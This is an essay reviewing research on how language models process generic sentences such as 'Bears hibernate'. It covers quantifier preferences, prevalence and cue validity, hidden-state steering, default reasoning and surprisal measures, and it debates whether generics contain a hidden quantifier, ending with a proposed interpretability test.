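Collacciani and Rambelli (2023), in *Interpretation of Generalization in Masked Language Models*, compared a noun's hidden states with and without a quantifier. They used BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, and 207 generic sentences such as "Strawberries have a sweet flavor". At each layer they correlated the state for "strawberries" in the generic sentence with its state after the quantifiers "few", "some", "many", "most" or "all". In BERT's middle layers the correlation stayed above 0.9 for every quantifier. In later layers the correlations differed slightly between quantifiers, and the generic noun's state was closest to its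 state after "some" in BERT and after "all" in RoBERTa.

These differences were so small that Collacciani and Rambelli found it hard to say how a quantifier's meaning affected the noun. Any word placed before a noun will slightly change the model's representation of it, so we would also need to measure how much "fresh" changes it in "fresh strawberries".

The models' predictions changed more clearly with the task. When the researchers put a blank before the generic sentence, BERT preferred "some" to "all". When they gave the generic sentence first and then asked which quantifier it meant, every model preferred "all", even for invented categories. People show a similar asymmetry. The psychologist Andrei Cimpian and colleagues found that people accept a generic about an invented animal when, on average, fewer than 70% of the animals have the property, but people who hear only the generic assume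 nearly all of them do.

A larger study found little sign that the models understood the quantifiers themselves. Collacciani, Rambelli and Bolognesi (2024), in *Quantifying Generalizations*, used sentences like "Unicycles clean dishes", which becomes true if we put "No" in front. A model that uses the meaning of "no" should give "No unicycles clean dishes" a higher probability than "All unicycles clean dishes". But most of the models, which included GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, tended to favour "some", "most" and "all" whatever the rest of the sentence was. The researchers point out that people's brain responses while reading are also fairly insensitive to quantifiers, although their considered judgements do reflect them.

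### Bears, all bears and some bears

In 2002 the psychologist Susan Gelman and colleagues told children and adults that "all bears", "bears", or "some bears" had a new property, then asked whether a particular bear had it. Adults and children as young as four were most willing to say yes after "all bears", less after "bears", and least after "some bears".

In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) repeated Gelman's experiment with models. Gelman had used pictures, so they chose ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Like Gelman, they began with pretests, because a model that can't recognize a bear or interpret "all" could give the expected answers by accident, or fail for reasons unrelated to generics.

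The first pretest covered 1,222 categories, with five pictures of each. For a picture of an aardvark, a model had to answer yes when asked whether the picture contained an aardvark, and no when asked about a cougar, a panda and stained glass. A category counted only if the model answered all 20 questions correctly, and the best model did so for 66% of categories. The second pretest used pictures and short texts, such as one about 20 blocks on a table, all red. Many models answered no when asked whether all the blocks were red. Only two, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, were close to perfect throughout.

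The researchers ran the main test on these two models, using 50 living and 50 nonliving categories that both models had identified perfectly. The researchers invented ten properties for each group, such as having "the T9 hormone" for the living ones. After a premise about "all bears", "bears" or "some bears", for example, they asked whether "this bear" had the property. A version without pictures used "my bear" instead of "this bear". The score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

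Both models produced the same order as people, with "all" highest, then the generic, then "some". Pictures did not change the order. After a generic, the models were less likely to extend a property to an individual when the category was nonliving. That may be because people mostly use generics to talk about animals, but nobody seems to have tested people on nonliving categories using Gelman's test.

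A middle score for generics doesn't by itself show that a model treats them as a separate type of statement. If it read "bears" as "all bears" half the time and as "some bears" the other half, the average would also fall in between. The hidden states give some evidence against this. Padmanabhan and colleagues took the larger model's state at the end of each of six sentences:

- All bears are daxable / Every bear is daxable
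- Bears are daxable / A bear is daxable
- Some bears are daxable / Certain bears are daxable

They then plotted the states along the two directions of greatest variation. From about layer 13 of 36, the states for sentences that support similar inferences were closest together. The pattern was clearest at layer 18, where the two generics overlapped but lay apart from the other two pairs. If the states reflected only wording, we would instead expect six separate clusters, or perhaps "every bear is" next to "a bear is", since both are singular.

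This is good evidence that the model does more than register the presence of "all" or "some", but not that it uses the grouping to answer. The researchers say that they did no causal test and that plots with so few dimensions can favour some information over other information. One causal test would be to copy the state from the end of "Some bears are daxable" into "Bears are daxable" and see whether the model became less willing to say that my bear is daxable. Copying the whole state would also copy information about the word "some", so the researchers would have to find the part that the two "some" sentences share.

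"A bear is daxable" also grouped with "Bears are daxable". Both sentences generalize over bears, but only "bears", not "a bear", works with a predicate like "extinct". A state the two sentences share therefore probably concerns what to expect of individual bears, and need not involve the species as a separate thing.

### Why models accept "Ducks lay eggs"

In 2022, Ryu, Yang and Park found that two ratings went a long way towards explaining why people accept some generics, such as "Ducks lay eggs", and reject others. Prevalence (P) is how likely a duck is to lay eggs, from 0 to 100. Cue validity (C) is how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck, from −3 (very unlikely) to +3 (very likely). For sentences that attribute a property to a kind, they predicted how acceptable people would find the sentence, A, on a scale from −3 to +3:

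A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

Suppose only a few members of a kind have some property, but it is very distinctive, so that P = 10 and C = 2.5. Suppose another property is common but undistinctive, with P = 50 and C = −0.5. The predictions are:

rare but distinctive: −1.81 + 0.40 + 2.90 − 0.25 = 1.24

common but undistinctive: −1.81 + 2.00 − 0.58 + 0.25 = −0.14

People should accept the first generic and be slightly inclined to reject the second, even though five times as many members have the property in the second. The last term makes distinctiveness matter less as a property becomes more common. At a prevalence of 10, one extra point of cue validity adds 1.06 to the prediction, but at 100 it adds 0.16.

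Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked the same questions of twelve models, including two reasoning models released in 2026. They used 64 property sentences with human acceptability ratings and 582 from naturally occurring text without them. The models found generics more acceptable when the property was more common or more distinctive, and distinctiveness usually mattered less for common properties, as it does for people. The researchers estimated this last effect 48 times, using different models, sentences and sources of ratings. The effect was in the same direction as in people in 43 estimates, but only 14 of these were statistically significant. No significant estimate was in the opposite direction.

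On the sentences with human ratings, the formula's two factors explained 55% of the variation in people's judgements and 3% to 42% of the variation in models' judgements, depending on the model. Because this left much of the variation unexplained, Abassy and colleagues also tested whether it mattered if a property was characteristic of the kind, meaning that the kind is disposed to have it, or striking, meaning dangerous or otherwise remarkable.

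Most models accepted generics more readily when the property was characteristic of the kind, even after allowing for prevalence and cue validity. For example, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, and nearly all the models rated right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians. Whether a property was striking made little difference. The models identified carrying malaria as alarming, but they didn't accept a generic more readily for that reason. This departs from Leslie's account of human judgements. The evidence about people has also become less clear, because a 2026 study by Hermans and colleagues found that danger mattered only for properties of intermediate prevalence.

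Of the factors in the study, being characteristic comes closest to a fact about the kind. It resembles the principled connection that people see between dogs and having four legs, but not between barns and being red. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan tested this distinction in *Failures and successes to learn a core conceptual distinction* by comparing statements such as "Airplanes have wings" with "Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings". On a scale that ends at 3, adding the reason lowered people's average rating only from 2.9 to 2.6 for wings, but from 1.8 to 0.6 for "Airplanes have passengers". GPT-4's ratings separated the two types of property even when the researchers controlled for how common each property was, while GPT-3.5's barely did. Small models like BERT failed, but the researchers tested them by measuring the similarity between word vectors instead of asking questions,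 so the comparison with GPT-4 isn't quite fair.

Even in the 2026 study, only seven of the twelve models made the distinction reliably. After the researchers controlled for prevalence, those seven rated properties like laying eggs (for ducks) as more characteristic than properties like having radios (for cars). The difference wasn't significant for the other five.

### Truth, and steering the judgement

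Abassy and colleagues also asked the smaller models to explain their judgements, and the explanations often referred to whether a sentence was factually correct or claimed too much. When all twelve models rated sentences for factual accuracy, these ratings predicted acceptability better than any other factor in almost every model. They also accounted for most of what the other factors had explained.

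I would be wary of treating this as an explanation.

We wanted to know why "Ducks lay eggs" counts as accurate when "Ducks are female" doesn't, but asking whether a sentence is accurate is very close to asking whether it is acceptable. Still, the models rejected as unacceptable up to a quarter of the sentences they rated accurate. A sentence can be true of most members and still make a poor generic, as "Humans are over three years old" does. Accuracy also depends on more than how many members have the property. The models rated "Engineers are male" inaccurate, even though they answered that most engineers are male.

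To find out whether these factors affect the judgement inside a model, the researchers turned to the six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each factor, they looked for a direction in the hidden states that followed the model's ratings of that factor while the other ratings stayed constant. They then changed the state in two ways while the model judged a generic. In steering, they pushed the state along the direction. In a swap, they gave sentences with low ratings for a factor the position of sentences with high ratings along its direction, and vice versa, which keeps the change to a realistic size. The table gives the lowest and highest effects among the six models, in points on the seven-point scale:

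| Direction | Steering, per unit of push | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.59 to 2.50 | 0.05 to 1.79 |
| Prevalence | 0.47 to 1.82 | 0.11 to 0.72 |
| Cue validity | 0.30 to 1.81 | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| Characteristic property | 0.18 to 1.52 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Striking property | 0.22 to 0.51 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Claiming too much | −0.88 to −0.11 | −0.58 to 0.00 |
| Random | −0.09 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

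The row for claiming too much is an important control. Most of the ratings used the same scale as acceptability, so a direction might have encoded only "answer with a high number". In that case, pushing towards a high rating for claiming too much would have raised acceptability, but it lowered acceptability in every model.

The swaps are more informative than the steering about what the models normally do. Strong steering along the direction for striking properties had a clear effect, but a swap had almost none, which fits the finding that the models' judgements don't depend on whether a property is striking. Prevalence and cue validity passed both tests in all six models, so the models seem to use information about how common and how distinctive a property is. This is causal evidence, which the bears experiment lacks, about how they generalize over the members of a kind, but it doesn't show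 that they represent the kind as anything beyond its members.

### Exceptions and default reasoning

Someone who understands "Birds fly" can accept that penguins don't fly without giving up the generalization. Models often have trouble with this. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, found that models accepted some generics presented alone but rejected them after seeing an exception. Several models did this with "A bobsleigh is driven by a single driver". Sometimes even a supporting example changed a model's answer, though such an example gives no reason to revise the generalization.

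Models also tend to turn generics into universal claims. In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) generated about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics. They found evidence that models conflate statements like "Birds can fly" with "All birds can fly". People make this mistake too, for example when they accept "All ducks lay eggs".

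Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on default reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that we would withdraw if we learned more. For example, we can conclude from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The best models were right about 96% of the time on 15 uncontroversial patterns of this sort, and the worst scored far below chance. Models answered much the same way about invented kinds such as "zarpies" as about real ones, so the good scores didn't depend on knowing about the animals.

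But the researchers also asked whether such conclusions follow deductively, meaning that they must be true if the premises are. "Adults have driving licenses" doesn't guarantee that Mary, an adult, has one, whereas "All adults have driving licenses" does. For this simplest pattern, the average results across the 28 models were:

| Premise | Question | Correct answer | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
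| Generic | Can we infer it by default? | yes | 81% |
| Generic | Does it follow deductively? | no | 25% |
| "All" | Does it follow deductively? | yes | 75% |

The models said yes about three quarters of the time or more in every row. They may have read the generic as "all", failed to distinguish default from deductive inference, or just preferred to say yes, but the results don't show which. Asking models to reason step by step first often made their answers worse, partly because they began to treat exceptions as counterexamples. All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

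These tests mostly measure how a model represents the members of a kind. A model that treats "Bears hibernate" as "All bears hibernate" gets the generalization wrong, but it could still represent the species separately from individual bears. A model with no separate representation of the species could also handle every exception correctly by tracking what individual bears are usually like.

### What "extinct" and "widespread" would add

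Kirkpatrick and Sterken set aside sentences about a kind itself, such as "The potato was first cultivated in South America", and the other experiments on models also concentrate on properties that individuals can have. No published experiment seems to test whether models treat "extinct" and "widespread" as true of kinds but not of their members. Suitable sentences for such a test already exist. *MGen* (2025), a collection of millions of naturally occurring generics, defines generics to include claims about kinds themselves, such as "dinosaurs are extinct". *Specifying Genericity through Inclusiveness and Abstractness Continuous Scales* (2024), a study of human annotations, also separates sentences like "Tigers are widespread" from those about individual tigers.

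Cascino (2025), in *A is for a-generics*, asked English speakers to rate sentences such as "The computer has transformed education" and "A computer has transformed education". People found sentences with "a" less acceptable the more the predicate applied to a group as a whole, but sentences with "the" showed no such drop. A researcher could check whether models make the same distinction by comparing "Dodos are extinct" with "A dodo is extinct". "Endangered" would be a worse choice, since people sometimes call a single animal endangered when they mean that its species is.

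Good ratings wouldn't be enough, because a model could learn from text that "extinct" rarely follows "a penguin" without learning why. Inferences are harder to get right by that route. Suppose we tell a model a story in which bears have some property and then ask about one bear and about a narrower kind:

| In the story, bears are... | Is my bear...? | Are polar bears...? |
|---|---|---|
| furry | almost certainly | almost certainly |
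| extinct | doesn't apply to one bear | yes |
| widespread | doesn't apply to one bear | not necessarily |

If all bears are extinct, polar bears must be extinct too, but "extinct" doesn't apply to an individual bear. A model that always passed properties down from the general to the specific would wrongly apply "extinct" to the individual bear, while one that never passed "extinct" down would be wrong about polar bears. To get both right, a model has to treat polar bears as a kind and the individual bear as a member, even though both fall under "bear". The experiments with robins and birds don't require this distinction because they test only whether one category falls under another.

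To test whether hidden states separate a kind from its members, a researcher could use the same sentence with two meanings. One prompt could begin with "Animals are daxable if they have a certain hormone" and another with "Animals are daxable if they live on at least three continents", and both could continue with "Bears are daxable". The first definition can apply to a single bear, but the second can only apply to bears as a kind. Because the definition comes first, even a model that processes text from left to right could have different hidden states at "Bears" in the two prompts.

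The researcher could look for a part of the model's state that separates the two meanings across many definitions and animals, then swap that part between prompts whose definitions were not used in the search. If the swap changed the model's answer about whether my bear is daxable, but the model could still recall the definition and still answered that bears are mammals, the model would be using a distinction between predicates of kinds and predicates of members. Each type should include some definitions that mention places and some that mention bodies, because otherwise the swap might only exchange information about geography for information about biology.

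## Can evidence from models decide between theories of meaning?

Semanticists have argued for decades about whether "Tigers are striped" contains the hidden quantifier Gen or just applies a property to a kind, mostly using their own judgements about sentences. Language models offer a new source of evidence, because they have learned from far more generic sentences than any linguist could collect. The most developed attempt to use it is by Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues (2026), who conclude in *Generics are not quantificational* that generics contain no quantifier. Their approach builds on a measure from Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*

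### Surprisal and the best-fitting quantifier

The measure starts from surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is to a model:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A sentence's total surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals, but it is a poor guide even to grammar. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give an example in which GPT-2 assigns about 49 bits to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and about 55 to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second has rarer words.

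To avoid this problem, the 2024 paper compares versions of the same sentence and counts only the words after the verb. For "Tigers have stripes", the question is which opening makes "stripes" easiest to predict. Here is how it works with invented probabilities:

| Opening | Probability of "stripes" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Tigers have | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| All tigers have | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Most tigers have | 1/16 | 4 bits |
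| Some tigers have | 1/32 | 5 bits |

The p-acceptable quantifier is the one that gives the property the lowest surprisal, in this case "all". If the property takes several tokens, the measure averages their surprisals. The measure doesn't include the probability of the opening, so it doesn't matter that people rarely write "all tigers".

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues applied the measure to three Mistral models using ConGen, a collection of 2,873 sentences written by people, along with the text around them. There are 970 generics, such as "Swimmers have long torsos", and the rest of the sentences begin with "all", "most" or "some". About three quarters of the sentences come from a large web collection that may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers added Reddit comments from 2024 as a check.

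The p-acceptable quantifier was most often the one the writer had used. For sentences written with "some", the models sometimes preferred "most" but rarely "all", as one would hope. The researchers then removed the option of no quantifier to see which explicit quantifier suited each generic best. "All" and "most" were each best for about 40% of the generics, and "some" was best for about 18%. The "some" group included "Plastics bind heavy metals" and "Berries are toxic to humans but loved by birds". Few sentences in that group described anything as striking as carrying malaria, philosophers' favourite example of a property that few members of a kind have.

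Seeing about 20 tokens of the preceding text, roughly one sentence, also made the models about 20% more accurate at identifying generics, but helped much less with quantified sentences. Text from unrelated documents didn't help at all. The philosopher Rachel Sterken has argued that context determines which generalization Gen expresses, much as it determines what "that" refers to. The result gives her view only limited support, because the proportions of generics that suited "all", "most" and "some" hardly changed with context. These stable proportions don't rule out her view, since individual sentences could have switched from one quantifier to another without changing the totals.

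P-acceptability measures how people use sentences, not whether they are true. "Some tigers have stripes" is true, since all of them do, but it is odd to say because it suggests that other tigers don't. A model trained on human text should therefore assign a low probability to "stripes" after "Some tigers have", and the sentence will score as unacceptable despite being true. Linguists usually attribute the oddness to pragmatics, the conclusions that listeners draw from a speaker's choice of words, rather than to the meaning of "some".

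An experiment on stereotypes suggests that wording has a large effect on which quantifier fits a sentence best. For negative stereotypes about real social groups, "all" usually fit best when the subject was a bare plural. When the researchers changed the subject to "people who are" followed by the group's name, "some" became the most common choice. Both subjects describe the same people, so on the Gen analysis the quantifier ranges over the same set. A defender of kind reference could reply that only the bare plural names a kind. But careful writers may prefer the longer phrase, in which case the result supports neither theory.

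Abassy and colleagues repeated the quantifier test with six other models and found that the best-fitting quantifier follows prevalence, with "all" for the most common properties and "some" for the rarest. The quantifier is therefore a reasonable gauge of how many members of a kind have a property, but people's acceptance of generics depends on more than prevalence.

### From distribution to logical form

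The 2026 paper compares thousands of generics with quantified sentences, again using models' probabilities. In Abassy and colleagues' summary, it argues that no single quantifier preserves a generic's meaning. The argument seems to go like this:

1. If a generic contains a hidden quantifier, some sentence with an explicit quantifier should mean much the same.
2. People should use sentences that mean much the same in similar ways.
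3. Models' probabilities are a good guide to how people use quantified sentences, because they recover many known facts about what quantifiers mean.
4. Those probabilities show that people use generics differently from their quantified counterparts.
5. So generics don't contain a quantifier.

The claims about probabilities are plausible, given how well the earlier measure did. The claim that Gen must have an explicit counterpart is harder to accept. "Most" and "few" are both quantifiers, and people use them very differently, so a difference in use can't by itself show that something isn't a quantifier. Gen could be another quantifier with its own meaning. Ruling this out would require a pattern that all quantifiers share and generics lack. The 2024 paper also tested only "all", "most" and "some", and it acknowledges that Gen may be more like adverbs such as "usually", which is how most of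 its defenders think of it.

Words with the same meaning can also be used differently. "Start" and "commence" appear in different kinds of texts, but nobody thinks they give sentences different logical forms. Generics might differ from "most" sentences partly because writers use "most" when they have counted something or want to sound cautious.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that "tigers" names a kind. It would also support Leslie's theory of default generalizations, which *MGen* likewise classes as non-quantificational. Still, defenders of Gen model it on explicit quantifiers, so they should be able to explain how it differs from them.

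Both papers rely on the probabilities a model outputs, but two models could compute the same probabilities differently. One might process "Bears hibernate" with the parts it uses for "Bears usually hibernate", and the other with the parts it uses for "Bears are widespread". Only interventions on hidden states could distinguish them. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites an experiment of this type on syntax, in which Boguraev and colleagues changed parts of a network and found structure that related English constructions share. Nobody seems to have tried this with generics and quantifiers.

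### The case for learning from models

Futrell and Mahowald hold that language models can't replace linguistic theory but can teach linguists a good deal. They think models have learned something like what people learn, and that the inner workings of models are much easier to study. *You Can't Fight in Here!* is their reply to the 25 commentaries on their 2026 article.

Part of their case is that researchers can control the text a model is trained on. Ahuja and colleagues trained models on text in which every verb came right after its subject. Given "the key to the cabinets", the models still preferred "is" to "are", although every verb in their training text agreed with the word right before it. Researchers could similarly remove every sentence containing "most", "usually" and similar words, and test whether a model still learned that generics tolerate exceptions. If it did, that would support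 Leslie's idea that generics don't depend on an understanding of quantifiers.

Futrell and Mahowald also appeal to Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle. According to this principle, a problem with many competing constraints probably has only a few solutions, so different systems that solve it are likely to solve it in similar ways. Sorting a list of numbers, by contrast, can be done in many ways. Vision is the best example of the principle. A network trained to recognize objects developed edge detectors in its early layers, like those in the brain, and its later layers resembled later stages of visual processing in primates. Padmanabhan and colleagues apply the principle to generics, which have been among the hardest puzzles in the psychology of language.

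It is reasonable to hope that evidence from models can decide between theories of meaning, but the range of possible mechanisms may be less constrained for generics than for vision. After fifty years, several theories still fit most of people's judgements about generics, which suggests that more than one mechanism could produce those judgements.

The principle doesn't require a neat match between linguists' structures and parts of a network. Futrell and Mahowald borrow Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which can be used to explain and predict what a system does even if no single mechanism corresponds to it. For example, most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, though they have never thought about it and probably have no brain state specific to that belief. Futrell and Mahowald think the structures in linguistic theory may be real in the same way.

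This makes it harder to use hidden states against a theory. If Gen is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, researchers could search a model thoroughly, find no state that corresponds to it, and still have no reason to call it a fiction. *The language of real patterns*, a commentary by Nefdt and Ladyman, also questions whether language technology and formal linguistics will converge on the same patterns. Millière (2026) is more optimistic and expects work on models' internals to reveal which algorithms the models use for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald welcome that work but doubt that the answers will be so clean.

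Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models are not about natural language* that models are useless for linguistics because they analyse strings of words statistically, while people have an internal system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can learn from strings without being limited to representing strings. Children, for example, learn more than sounds when they learn language from sounds.

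*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) argues that models often learn languages with unnatural rules as easily as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald dispute Bowers and Mitchell's reading of the main study, in which all the impossible versions of English were harder to learn than English. They add that in one experiment people learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as real Italian. This dispute concerns grammar, such as word order, so it is hard to see how it bears on nouns.

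Another worry is that a model may be evidence about its training text and not about English. *Modelling Language* (2024) answers that developers deliberately train models to generalize beyond the text, whereas a compressed image is supposed to reproduce the original. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, similarly think that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language, to the extent that they capture what is possible in it and not only what people have written.

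### Would a model's solution be ours?

Even if a model had something very like Gen, Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, would see little reason to expect the same in people. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything humans have written, and asks why the mechanisms in their brains should match ours. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by sound, so the same ability can have different causes. Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, raise the related concern that a model's probabilities may predict how difficult people find a sentence without explaining the mental steps they take to understand it.

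Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a few sharks whose brains were easy to examine. The scientists would have to rethink what catching prey requires, and might find a more abstract description that fits both animals.

That is a good defence of studying models, but it doesn't help much to choose between Gen and kind predication. The two theories are rivals in the way that electric fields and sound are, since each describes a different route to roughly the same judgements. Finding one mechanism in a model wouldn't show which one people use. It is easier to use a model to show that a mechanism is unnecessary. If a model judged generics as people do without anything like Gen inside it, such judgements wouldn't require Gen.

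### Truth conditions and processing

Many semanticists would say that hidden states are irrelevant to their theories, which describe when a sentence is true and not how anyone works this out. Chierchia's theory, which uses functions from situations to groups of dogs, is a clear example. In *What ever happened to meaning?*, Goodale and Mascarenhas defend formal semantics against what they see as Futrell and Mahowald's dismissal of it. Futrell and Mahowald describe Goodale and Mascarenhas as holding that the theory can treat words like "lion" as placeholders and concentrate on how meanings combine.

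Futrell and Mahowald compare this with Mendel's laws of inheritance, which still held after the discovery of DNA, though it would be strange for biologists to stop there. They also think that if formal semantic structure is central to linguistic ability, researchers should be able to recover it from any system that has the ability. In the 2010s, some researchers tried to build such a system by hand, treating some words as vectors and others as operations on vectors. The approach didn't scale, but today's models might have developed something similar by themselves.

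A semantic theory could be true of English even if its structure can't be recovered from a model, just as a calculator gets the right answers without containing the axioms of arithmetic. The claim that the structure should be recoverable is therefore too strong. However, not all semanticists separate meaning from processing so sharply. Pietroski (2020), in *Précis of Conjoining Meanings*, treats meanings as instructions for building concepts, so on his view what happens inside a speaker matters a great deal.

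Testing a semantic theory on inner states, whether a model's or a person's, requires a linking assumption, a claim about how differences in logical form show up in processing. In 2011, Jeffrey Lidz, Pietroski and colleagues proposed that people tend to check whether a sentence is true by the procedure its logical form suggests. When people judged whether most of the dots on a screen were blue, they seemed to compare the number of blue dots with the total number minus the blue ones, even when they could have looked at the other dots directly. Experiments like this can favour one account of "most" over another with the same truth conditions, but only for someone who accepts the linking assumption.

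### Finding what one looks for

A probe trained to distinguish "quantifier" from "kind" will sort every sentence into one of the two, even if the model makes no such distinction. Comparing its results with those from random labels and untrained networks helps to detect structure that comes from the probe rather than the model, but it can't reveal a category that nobody thought to include.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which level is the real one, and the best way to divide a network may also depend on what we want to explain or control. If so, one researcher might find a useful "Gen" variable in a model and another a useful "kind" variable, and both could be right. The experiment therefore has to test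 a point on which the theories contradict each other.

A related danger is that researchers who choose the model, the layer and the method after seeing the results could find support for either Gen or kind predication, so they have to make these choices first. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes a similar criticism of surprisal theory, which holds that the difficulty of reading a word rises linearly with its surprisal. The paper argues that for almost any set of difficulty scores, one can construct a language model whose surprisals fit them perfectly. The theory is therefore empty until someone specifies which models are allowed and how to choose among them.

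### A test of Gen against kind reference

Kirkpatrick's argument about negation can be turned into a test. If "bears" is simply a name, "Bears are not daxable" and "It is not the case that bears are daxable" should mean the same, just as "Bruno is not daxable" and "It is not the case that Bruno is daxable" do. With "usually", the position of the negation matters. "Bears are usually not daxable" means that most bears aren't, while "It is not the case that bears are usually daxable" could be true if half of them are.

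People seem to hear a difference in the generic sentences too. But the difference might be pragmatic, because a speaker who chooses such a long-winded denial may be hinting that the short one goes too far. We can't tell from answers alone whether the difference comes from a hidden quantifier or from this sort of hint. We might be able to tell from hidden states if we assume that a model represents a distinction in logical form with the same part of its hidden state wherever the distinction exists, and that this part doesn't affect its answers where the distinction doesn't exist. Without a linking assumption like this, neither theory predicts anything about hidden states.

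The test would have four steps:

1. Tell the model that an animal is daxable if it has a certain hormone, add one of the two sentences with "usually", and ask how likely it is that my bear is daxable. The model should think it less likely after "Bears are usually not daxable".
2. Use distributed alignment search to find a part of the state at the end of the sentence that exchanges the two answers when researchers swap it between prompts. The search should cover many animals and several adverbs, with others kept back for testing.
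3. Swap the same part between the two generic sentences and ask about my bear again.
4. Do the same with the two sentences about Bruno, and with the generic sentences after a definition that fits only a whole species, such as living on three continents. The questions should then be whether Bruno is daxable and whether bears are.

Given the linking assumption, the theories predict these effects of the swap:

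| Sentences | If generics contain Gen | If "bears" just names a kind |
|---|---|---|
| With "usually" | answers change | answers change |
| About Bruno | no change | no change |
| About bears, species definition | no change | no change |
| About bears, hormone definition | answers change | no change |

The theories predict different results only in the last row. The other rows check the linking assumption. If the swap failed with new adverbs or changed the answers about Bruno, we could not use the last row to decide between the theories. The swap might also fail simply because later tokens can attend to the word "not" itself, so researchers may have to swap the state at several tokens at once.

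If the answers in the last row did change, the part might carry only the conclusion that my bear probably isn't daxable, whatever structure led to it. To check, researchers could find a second part using sentences without a negation, such as "A bear has little chance of being daxable" and "A bear has an even chance of being daxable". If swapping that part worked just as well on the generics, the model would be representing the same conclusion for the sentences, but not necessarily the same logical form.

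A change that survived this check would count against simple kind predication. Finding no change would be weaker evidence against Gen, because on some definitions of Gen the two negations are equivalent. Guerrini's view, on which "bears" names a kind and a further operator applies the property to its members, would need a separate comparison. If this view is right, a part found using "The bears on this island are not daxable" and its longer counterpart should work at least as well on generics as the part found using the "usually" sentences.

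Psychologists could look for the same overlap in English speakers, for example by testing whether practice with the "usually" sentences changes how people understand the negated generics but not the sentences about Bruno. If people and several separately trained models all showed the overlap, that would be some evidence for the convergence that Futrell and Mahowald expect.
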